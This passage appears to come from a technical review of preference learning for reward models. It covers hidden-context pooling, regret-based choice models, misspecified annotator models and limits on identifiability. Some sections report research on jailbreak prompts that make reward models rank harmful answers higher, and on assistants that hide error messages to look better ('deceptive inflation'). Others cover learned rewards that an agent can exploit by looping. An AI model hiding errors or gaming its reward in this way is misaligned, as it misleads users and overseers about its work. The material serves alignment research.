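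The erratic policy beats the steady one whenever it succeeds, which is 70% of the time. Against the weak policy, it wins outright with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. The two tie with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, and half of those ties go to the erratic policy, so it again wins 70% of the time.

| Policy | Average score | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted utility |
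|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.85 | 30% (erratic), 70% (weak) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Erratic | 0.70 | 70% (steady), 70% (weak) | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Weak | 0.30 | 30% (steady), 30% (erratic) | 0.30 | −0.58 |

When the steady policy loses to the erratic one, the margin is 0.1 or 0.2, and when it wins, the margin is 0.8 or 0.9. Each result counts as one win in the comparisons regardless of margin, which Badithela and colleagues call a flattening effect. In six simulated runs with 1,000 comparisons each, a procedure that used confidence intervals and was meant to err no more than 5% of the time endorsed a wrong ranking in five runs and reached no decision in the sixth.

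The example is a mis-ranking only if the score gives partial success the right value. The steady policy never finishes the task, so a user who needs it finished would be right to prefer the erratic one. Badithela and colleagues define the true order by average score. They recommend averaging scores instead of comparing trials in robotics, where evaluators can usually measure the score directly. They still see value in comparisons where no precise shared measure exists, as with the quality of a chatbot's replies.

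### How much an intense minority should count

Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to treating average utility as the true utility. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Suppose 1% of users would each gain 100 units of utility from replies that promote their cause, and everyone else would lose 1. The average utility of such replies is +0.01, so a learner that recovered this average perfectly would rank them above neutral replies. Ordinary preference learning would rank them far below neutral replies, since they would win only 1% of comparisons.

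It is also hard to show that one person's 100 is on the same scale as another person's 1. The Borda count avoids this problem because each person contributes a percentile between 0 and 1, whatever the stakes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) argues that average utility has the stronger foundations when the sizes of utilities are meaningful. The sizes are plausibly meaningful for money towards college, but much less so for annoyance at a reply's politics. Someone who thinks every person should have an equal say may not consider the learned order in the grant example a mistake.

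But the Borda count has weaknesses as a voting rule too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can pass over an outcome that beats every other one head to head, as A does in the three-outcome example. The Borda count also rewards people who misstate their preferences. Say that three annotators rank three replies A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A comes first, winning 80% of its comparisons to B's 70%. If the two who favour B falsely rank A last, A's share drops to 60% and B comes first.

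Pooling can reverse the order of two outcomes only if that order differs across people, criteria or circumstances. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if one outcome is better than another in every hidden context, it has the higher Borda count, so the learned utility ranks the two correctly in the infinite-data limit.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect in data used to train chatbots. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of replies by which was more helpful and honest, and others by which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both together without marking which labels were which.

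The test used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the team had one safe and one harmful answer, and they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human annotators about which of two replies to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Training labels | Harmful answer ranked higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
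|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing the labels raised the number of prompts with a harmful answer on top from 7 to 47. Using the harmlessness model alone doesn't solve the problem, because its accuracy on helpfulness is no better than chance.

The team had to alter the data to get a clear effect. In the original collection, most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while those in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests. Models trained on both parts could infer the criterion from the prompt, so it was not really hidden. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers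 had agreed with those annotators.

The experiment shows that mixing criteria can train a reward model to rank harmful answers above harmless ones, but it is weaker evidence that the Borda count causes this. A learner that perfectly averaged helpfulness and harmlessness would also rank a harmful answer first whenever the gain in helpfulness was large enough. The mixed model's 25.1% is slightly below 28%, the midpoint between the two single-criterion models.

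### Fitting a spread of utilities

The same team proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each outcome a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. One version fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ to each outcome, and assumes that

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The other version, called categorical, divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten evenly spaced levels and fits a probability for each. In both versions, the learner chooses the spreads that make the recorded labels most probable.

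An outcome's spread can be inferred from its win rates against weak and strong rivals. A divisive outcome beats both about half the time, which requires a wide spread, while a mediocre outcome nearly always beats weak rivals and loses to strong ones, which requires a narrow spread. Unlike uncertainty due to a lack of data, this spread remains in the infinite-data limit. In the test with numbered outcomes, the method correctly found wide spreads only in the uncertain region.

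The spreads also give a measure of how much hidden context a whole dataset contains. The explained variance is

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]},$$

the share of all variation in utility that comes from differences between outcomes and not from hidden context. For the normal version it was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical version the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing without being told about it, but the same value of 0.53 meant a single criterion in one version and a mixture in the other. The measure is useful for comparing datasets with the same version, not as an absolute scale. Hadfield-Menell described detection as the method's main use, since a low value or a wide spread tells developers where to look more carefully at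 their data.

Developers can also use the spread to rank outcomes cautiously. The team scored each answer by the first percentile of its distribution, so an answer ranked high only if it did well in nearly every context. The share of prompts with the harmful answer on top fell to 13.4% (25 of 187) under the categorical version and to 20.3% under the normal version. The rankings from both cautious models matched human annotators' judgements of helpfulness about 66% of the time, two percentage points less often than those from the ordinary mixed model.

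The improvement came from the caution, not from better estimates of average utility. When the team ranked answers by the mean of the distribution, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, with 32.1% for the categorical version and 30.5% for the normal one. In the normal version, $a$ has a higher mean than $b$ exactly when the model expects $a$ to win most of their comparisons, so the grant reply would still come second.

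Ranking outcomes by their worst cases would also get the grant reply wrong. In the worst 1% of cases, including the information lowers a student's utility by 0.1, while leaving it out has no effect, so leaving it out would rank higher even if we knew everyone's utilities perfectly. The same rule would correctly rank the steady robot higher, since it never scores below 0.8. Ranking by the worst cases protects people from serious harm, but it can also deny a minority a large benefit.

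These experiments are three years old. The reward models were seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the harmful answers came from 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The percentages do not indicate how current chatbots behave, but the propositions about the Borda count hold for a model of any size.

### Later methods for mixed annotators

Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization also ranks outcomes by Borda count when annotators' preferences differ.

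Later experiments support using spreads to detect disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares reward models on two collections of labels, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Ordinary reward models gave similar scores whether annotators largely agreed or were divided. Models that fitted a spread could identify the divisive replies.

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) object that distributional preference learning does not record who holds which utility. This matters little for a single reply, but more for a sequence of decisions. Suppose each of two steps benefits one of two groups. A plan that benefits the same group twice is less fair than one that benefits each group once, but both plans have the same spread of utilities at each step.

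The method keeps a set of complete utility functions, which is meant to include each group's own. It goes through the labels in random order and discards the candidates that disagree with each label, unless that would discard them all. It repeats this with new random orders, makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again. On the test with harmful answers, ranking by the set's average gave 17.6%, and ranking by its tenth percentile gave 15.0%. The cautious categorical model gave 13.4%, which is better than the tenth-percentile result by only about three prompts.

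Other researchers try to recover the hidden context. *MiCRo* (2025) describes a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each subpopulation, with weights that depend on the prompt. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, infer a numerical code for each user from that user's earlier labels. They simulated users who each cared about one of four qualities: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness.

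An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit predicted about 57% of these users' choices. Distributional preference learning did no better, which is unsurprising because it does not distinguish between users. An earlier method with user codes also scored 57%, because it had learned to ignore the codes and was in effect using a single utility. Kim and Kim prevented this by inventing an opposite for each user, who reverses every answer, and training the system to give each pair opposite codes. Accuracy rose to about 62%. With only two types of user, the gain over an ordinary fit was about one percentage point.

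Even after separating users, the learner needs some sign of how strongly people feel to decide how much weight each user should get. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes using the time they take to answer. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence at a rate set by the difference in utility between the options, so larger differences tend to produce faster answers. In the grant example, the low-income students would answer almost at once, while the high-income students would hesitate because their utilities differ by only 0.1.

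## The case that the learner misreads what annotators are judging

A learner that misunderstands what annotators are judging can rank outcomes wrongly even if it knows who gave each label and how strongly they feel. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream. Alice is one person with settled tastes, so the mistake doesn't come from careless choices or from pooling different people's preferences.

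People who take this view blame the choice model and expect a better one to fix the problem. Their best-developed case is about annotators who compare short clips of behaviour.

### Reward collected and reward given up

In a task with many steps, a reward function gives each step a number, and the true utility of a complete run is the sum of its rewards. A clip shows only part of a run, so the learner has to assume how annotators judge it. Christiano and colleagues, and most researchers after them, assumed that annotators add up the rewards within the clip.

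Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best that the agent could have done from the same starting point. Let the value $V(s)$ of a position $s$ be the largest total reward that an agent can still collect from there. When nothing depends on chance, a clip that starts at $s$, ends at $s'$ and collects a total reward $R$ has

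$$\text{regret} = V(s) - \big(R + V(s')\big).$$

The probability that an annotator prefers one clip to another is then $\sigma$ of the other clip's regret minus its own.

Suppose a delivery robot pays 1 for every step until it reaches a door. Two clips both start five steps from the door and last two steps. In one the robot walks towards the door and ends three steps away, and in the other it walks in the opposite direction and ends seven steps away. Each clip collects −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that annotators will split evenly. The value of a position is minus its distance from the door, which gives

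$$\text{towards: } -5-(-2-3)=0, \qquad \text{away: } -5-(-2-7)=4.$$

The regret model predicts that 98% of labels will favour the robot that walks towards the door.

Summed reward and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe a car that speeds towards a brick wall, in a clip that stops just before the crash, and another car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The speeding car has collected 0 so far, but it has gone from safety to a certain crash, so its regret is 100. The scraped car has collected −5, but no better outcome was possible, so its regret is zero. Summed reward therefore favours the car that is about to crash.

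When outcomes depend on chance, the full definition of regret measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck. Suppose an agent can decline a gamble and receive nothing, or accept an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so accepting has no regret even if the agent loses, and declining has a regret of 0.5. Annotators who always prefer the larger collected reward would rank winning above declining and declining above losing. They would give the same rankings if the prize were 9, although accepting would then have a regret of 0.5 and declining would have none.

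### Tests on simulated and human labels

Knox and colleagues created 100 random delivery tasks on small grids to test how much a learner could gain from each kind of judgement. They used each choice model to label pairs of three-step clips, then had it learn a reward function from its own labels. The regret model produced near-optimal policies in more of the tasks at every number of labels, with or without random errors in the labels. A learner would therefore gain more from regret labels if people gave them, but the simulation did not test whether people do.

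The team recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery task in which a van earns 50 dollars at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 labels from 50 people. Because the team knew the rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted for each pair. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, the summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57.

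These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer the person gave. Regret describes people better, but it leaves much of their behaviour unexplained. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in collected reward, where people still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's position.

The regret model improved the learned policies less than the theory might suggest. With roughly 20 to 90 human labels, it led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour, although the regret model usually still scored slightly higher. The team had collected a second batch of labels specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that batch, that model did worse than moving at random.

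### An advantage mistaken for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the wrong choice model can do so well. A clip's regret is the sum of the regrets of its steps. A step's advantage is the negative of its regret, so it is zero for the best available step and below zero for any other. A learner that assumes annotators add up rewards can perfectly fit labels based on regret by assigning each step its advantage as its reward. The learner then treats the advantage function it has learned as the reward function.

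Every step in the door example has a true reward of −1. A step towards the door has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. The learner therefore concludes that the reward is 0 for a step towards the door and −2 for a step away.

These numbers can mis-rank complete runs. A robot that starts five steps from the door and walks straight to it has a true utility of −5. One that starts one step away, steps back and then walks to the door takes three steps, for a true utility of −3. The learned utilities are 0 and −2, which reverses the order. But no robot has to choose between these runs, because they start in different places. For runs with the same start, the total advantage equals the true total minus the value of the start, so the order is correct. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent trained on the exact advantage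 function has the same optimal policies as one trained on the true reward. It can even learn faster, because it is penalized immediately for a bad step.

If all clips have the same length, adding the same number to every step changes no comparison, so the labels don't determine that number. Suppose the learner happens to add 1.5. A step towards the door then earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5, so the robot gains 1 each time it walks back and forth, and it never goes through the door. Adding any number above 1 has this effect.

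Developers can reduce the problem by including clips that continue after a run has ended, with the reward for those idle steps fixed at zero. In the team's experiments, this moved the learned numbers closer to the right level, though not all the way. In 1,080 runs on small tasks, the team also compared treating the learned function as a reward with taking the step that has the highest advantage. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the team could predict which use did better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. They call the misreading "not particularly harmful" once developers deal with the constant, but warn that agents often still acquire an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing a task.

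Developers usually train chatbots to choose the highest-scoring reply to each message, as if the conversation ended there. If annotators judge replies by regret, this is the right way to use the score, because the score is an advantage and already takes the rest of the conversation into account. If developers instead added up the scores over a whole conversation, the constant would matter again, because a large enough one would reward the chatbot for keeping the user talking.

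### When a stepping stone looks like a goal

Marklund and colleagues reach a less comforting conclusion from similar labels. Their annotators judge a clip by the reward it collects plus the value of the position where it ends. If two clips start in the same place and nothing depends on chance, these annotators give the same labels as annotators who judge by regret, because the value of the starting position cancels. But their learner assigns a number to each position, whereas the learner in the advantage result assigns one to each step. With unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same start, the learned reward of every position equals its value plus a constant. The agent then earns credit each time it visits a position with good prospects, even if it never makes use of them.

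The example has three positions. Waiting gives a reward of 0, preparing gives −1, and the prize gives a large reward, say 20. After the prize, the agent returns to waiting, where it must stay for a long time, say 100 steps on average. The best policy repeats this cycle and earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

The value of preparing is about 18.6 higher than the value of waiting, because the prize comes next. The learner therefore scores waiting at 0, preparing at 18.6 and the prize at 19.8, ranking preparing above waiting even though preparing has the lower true reward. An agent that maximises the learned reward will prepare forever, because that gives it a learned reward of 18.6 per step instead of about 0.4 for going round the cycle. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

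Marklund and colleagues prove that shifting the learned reward even slightly towards value produces this result if the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. They expect similar problems in tasks where an agent can rarely reach the rewarding positions but can stay in unrewarding ones with good prospects. Whether the misreading does harm therefore depends on the task and on what the learner assigns its numbers to.

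Comparing complete runs avoids the issue because regret and summed reward give the same prediction when both runs start in the same place, continue to the end and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore uses complete runs for its simulated labels. However, a long run makes it harder to work out which steps led to the label.

Another difficulty is that the regret model assumes annotators can recognise the best available behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which annotators consider what is likely to follow a clip but need to know much less about how the task works than the regret model requires. For language models, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished answer by imagining how it will continue. An annotator can then prefer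 or reject the same unfinished answer depending on whether they expect it to succeed.

### Annotators who see only part of what happened

An annotator may be trying to judge the right thing and still lack the facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. In their model, the annotator sees some observations $o$, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares expected utilities under that belief:

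$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}[u \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid o']\big)\Big),$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the annotator answers. The learner assumes that the annotator saw everything, so in the infinite-data limit it learns how good each outcome looks.

Suppose that leaving the system untouched has a utility of 0, a failed installation with a visible error has −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error has −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The annotator sees the same clean log whether the system is untouched or the error is hidden. The learned utilities depend on how often the annotator suspects that a clean log hides a failure:

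| Outcome | True utility | Learned, if 20% suspicious | Learned, if 90% suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| System untouched | 0 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Failed, error visible | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Failed, error hidden | −6 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A trusting annotator teaches the learner that hiding an error is better than showing it, while a suspicious one teaches it that leaving the system alone is worse than a visible failure. No level of suspicion produces the true ranking, because the best and worst outcomes look identical to the annotator and so must receive the same score.

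Each mistake gives a trained system a different incentive. Lang and colleagues call behaviour that makes performance look better than it is deceptive inflation. They call accepting a worse result to make a good impression overjustification, for example by filling the screen with detailed logs. They prove that if each outcome always produces the same observations, a policy that maximises the learned utility without being truly optimal must do at least one of these. An annotator who knew exactly how often the assistant hides its errors, and who reasoned perfectly, would judge its average performance correctly, but Lang and colleagues consider such an annotator unrealistic.

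If the learner is given the annotator's beliefs, it can use a choice model that accounts for them. The labels then determine the true utilities up to a constant in some tasks, but not in the installation example, where they reveal only a weighted average of the utilities of the two outcomes with clean logs.

The learner's own beliefs may be mistaken. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to infer hidden facts, such as a user's goals, using an imperfect model of how those facts change. It separates the chance error in a Bradley-Terry fit from the error due to the imperfect model. A penalty on large weights adds a further bias.

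The analysis also shows when the error in mistaken beliefs stays bounded. If each step passes on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous step's error, the expected total error stays below $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the limit on the error that each step adds. That is twice the limit when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and ten times the limit when it is 0.9. The guarantee doesn't hold when $\alpha$ is 1 or more.

### Short-sighted annotators and options they never considered

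People often give too much weight to the near future. Suppose an annotator compares a plan that pays 1 now with a plan that pays 3 after ten steps. If each step of delay ought to reduce a reward by 2%, the later payment is worth $3 \times 0.98^{10} \approx 2.45$, so waiting is better. An annotator who discounts by 15% per step values it at 0.59 and tends to choose the immediate payment. A learner that assumes 2% discounting, and is given the immediate payment of 1, will fit these labels by estimating the later payment at 0.72, and so will rank the larger payment below the smaller one. Given the annotator's discount rate, it would recover the correct figure of 3.

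Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested many biases of this kind in 2021, using models from psychology. Their learners watched what a person did rather than asking for comparisons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that the wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduced them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that, in the same work, a learner that knew which bias a person had could infer the reward better from that person than from someone who acted optimally.

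The learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. If a customer buys a sandwich because the soup has sold out, a learner that assumes soup was available will infer that the customer prefers sandwiches to soup. Skalse and Abate report that Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such errors in 2020 and found them catastrophic in some cases.

Showing an annotator two outcomes side by side removes much of this risk, because the learner is given both options. The problem returns if annotators choose a favourite from a long list of replies without reading them all, since the learner will treat the unread replies as rejected. It also returns if annotators judge by regret, comparing each clip with the best alternative they can think of. For example, an annotator who doesn't know about a shortcut won't penalise a clip for taking the longer route.

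### How exact a choice model has to be

No model of people will ever be exact, so a better choice model only helps if a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct utility. Two groups of researchers have studied mathematically whether it does, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both analyse inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward function from observed behaviour rather than from comparisons.

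Hong and colleagues first prove that a learner can get a person's reward function badly wrong even when its model of that person's behaviour is almost exactly right. The theorem covers any task with a continuous range of actions, any finite record of what a person did, and any model of behaviour that the learner might assume. In every such case, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as one likes, and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones on record, but for whom the squared error in the learner's reward parameters is more than half the largest error possible.

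Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter near 0 makes low numbers attractive, and one near 1 makes high numbers attractive. The learner sees only one choice, the number 1, and infers a parameter near 1. The parameter is actually near 0, but the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide and the person gives it a billion times its proper weight, fewer than one choice in a thousand will fall there. The person's overall behaviour therefore barely differs from the learner's model, and the learner goes wrong only because it sees nothing but these rare choices. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

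Their other theorem gives grounds for optimism. If $\theta$ is the true set of reward parameters and $\hat\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\bar D,$$

where $\bar D$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model, over the situations that the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

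The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$. Roughly speaking, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further cannot make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that this natural-sounding condition fails in a simple case, a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when a parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

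They tested the bound on grid tasks and on a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The simulated players were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. They also trained a policy to imitate ten real players and gradually moved the learner's model closer to that policy. In all these tests, when the error in the model was small, the error in the inferred reward was small too. The learner inferred only one number in each test, such as the position of the landing pad, so there was little room for errors in several rewards to offset each other.

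The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues show that

$$\bar D \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and actual discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit on the divergence is 500. A model that picked among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

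### Why Skalse and Abate reach the opposite conclusion

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They prove that the standard models of behaviour cannot guarantee a good result if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead.

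Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or take a detour with two steps. A slightly short-sighted person acts with a discount factor of 0.97, although 0.98 would reflect the person's true interests. We can change any reward function by adding 970 to the first step of the detour and subtracting 1,000 from the second. This person values the detour the same as before, because $970 - 0.97 \times 1000 = 0$. But at the correct discount factor, the detour is now worse by 10, since $970 - 0.98 \times 1000 = -10$. If it was better than the direct route by less than 10 before the change, it is now worse. Two people with these reward functions would behave identically, so the learner must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

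Beliefs about where actions lead can hide a reversal in the same way. On a slippery grid, an attempt to move right takes the agent right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each a third of the time. The average reward is 1 if each of these moves earns 1, and also if moving straight right earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2. People who act as if the grid were slippery will therefore behave the same way under both reward functions. But if the grid is not slippery, the first function rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

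Much of the disagreement between Skalse and Abate and Hong and colleagues comes from how they measure error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that multiplying every reward by 100 changes this distance enormously but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but imply opposite rankings. Their own measure, which is more relevant to mis-ranking, is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. When the discount factor is wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible on this measure, and a reward function that treats all policies as equally good is already 0.5 from the truth.

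The two analyses also differ in which reward functions they assume could be true. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one fits the person's behaviour, which rules out the offsetting changes of 970 and 1,000. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases, and they describe strong log-concavity as "rather opaque". Their own standard is strict, because a single pair of reward functions that the learner confuses counts as a failure, even if nobody would ever have such rewards. They acknowledge that ruling out implausible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is not ruled out.

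Some errors don't matter even by their standard. A learner that assumes the wrong degree of consistency in people's choices still recovers the correct ranking of policies. This resembles the earlier result that a link function of the wrong steepness doesn't change the order of outcomes.

### From observed behaviour to comparisons

A version of the bound from Hong and colleagues does hold for comparisons, and it doesn't require log-concavity of the annotators. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of features, with true weights $w$ and learned weights $\hat w$. Let $D$ be the average divergence between the annotators' real win shares and the shares that the Bradley-Terry model would predict from the true weights. The learner minimises this kind of divergence, so at the true weights it can exceed the minimum by at most $D$. If the divergence curves upwards at a rate of at least $c$ in every direction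 between the two sets of weights, then

$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le D.$$

This limits the error in the weights but does not guarantee the right order of outcomes. In the example of the long reply, the true gap between the two replies was 0.4 and the learned gap was −0.4, so the squared error was 0.64. Here $D$ is about 0.079 and $c$ about 0.24, which gives a limit of 0.66, so the order is wrong even though the error is within the limit. To guarantee the right order for a pair this close, $D$ would have to be below about 0.019, and it would have to be smaller still for closer pairs.

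So for near-ties, comparisons are as sensitive as Skalse and Abate would predict. With a gap of 0.01, a bias that flips 0.5% of the labels reverses the order. The loss from choosing the wrong outcome is small, provided the true gap is as small as the one inferred from the labels.

That proviso fails in the detour example. An annotator with a discount factor of 0.97 would give the same labels under both reward functions, whether they compared the complete routes or judged each step by its regret. The true gap at the correct discount factor could be large, and more labels of either kind would not reveal it. Annotators could expose the difference by comparing the reward of the detour's second step with that of the direct route, but only if they ignored what comes before and after. The regret model assumes that people do not judge clips this way, and the delivery experiment suggests that this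 assumption is right.

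## The case that comparisons alone cannot reveal the true order

The two reward functions in the detour example produce identical labels, so even a perfect choice model could not show a learner which of them is true. Some researchers think this is the normal situation, because comparison data lack information that any method would need to recover the true order. A comparison records which outcome someone chose, but the true order also depends on how much the choice mattered and whether it was a mistake.

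### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose everyone in a population compares A with B and always chooses the one they like better. In both of two possible worlds, 60% of people prefer A by 1 point. The other 40% prefer B, by 1 point in the mild world and by 3 points in the intense world. The average lead of A over B is

$$\text{mild: } 0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1 = +0.2, \qquad \text{intense: } 0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6.$$

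A wins 60% of comparisons in both worlds, so the labels are identical. Ranking A first is wrong in the intense world, and ranking B first is wrong in the mild world. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the learner's chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 100%, so in at least one world it is right no more than half the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 3.4. For any learner that receives only comparisons and always gives the same answer to the same data, there is some population for which it fails to rank outcomes by average utility, even with unlimited labels on every pair. In their proof, A has a utility of 0 for everyone. B has a utility of 3 for half the people and −1 for the rest in one population, and 1 for half and −3 for the rest in another. B wins half of its comparisons in both populations, but its average utility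 is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The student-grant labels are ambiguous in the same way, since they would not change if the low-income students gained 0.1 instead of 5.

Comparing more outcomes does not remove the ambiguity. If we multiply all of one group's utilities by 3, its members still make the same choice on every pair. Even if 99% of people prefer A, B could have the higher average utility, because the remaining 1% might care more than 99 times as much.

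Inconsistent answers help here, as they did with the student grant. If everyone followed the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, A would win about 55% of comparisons in the mild world and 46% in the intense one, and the learned order would be right in both. But comparisons still couldn't distinguish some other populations. If about 34% of people prefer B by 3 points and the rest prefer A by 1, the labels split evenly, although B is better by 0.35 on average. If A and B switch places, the labels still split evenly, but A is better by 0.35.

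An even split can also come from indifference, because people with no preference still have to pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that no estimator can tell from anonymous two-way labels whether annotators are indifferent or divided into two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Letting annotators abstain would distinguish the two cases, though someone who abstains does not necessarily find the outcomes impossible to compare.

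### Preferences and mistakes leave the same record

The same difficulty arises with only one person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. The observer wants to divide this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which is the rule, including all the person's biases, that turns those wants into actions.

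Every reward function is provably compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because some planner (a way of turning rewards into choices) produces that behaviour whatever the reward. For example, someone who always takes tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, may prefer coffee and reliably choose the worse drink, or may want neither and take tea out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices.

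In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B is $\sigma(\beta(u(A)-u(B)))$, where $\beta$ is again the annotator's consistency. The reversed explanation changes the sign of both $\beta$ and $u$, which leaves every probability the same but reverses every ranking. The usual fit rules this out by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, much as Kallus assumed that annotators prefer better replies more often than not.

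Few people would object to that assumption, since hardly anyone believes that annotators systematically choose what they like least. Smaller mistakes are harder to rule out. In the long-reply example, the annotators added 0.8 for length, which made them prefer the worse reply. If they had good reason to value the extra length, the longer reply would be better, but their labels would be the same.

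### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy, measuring an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Saying that she acts this way and wants nothing adds only a few lines to that program, and so does saying that whatever she does is exactly what she wants. Both explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the true one, so it is about as simple.

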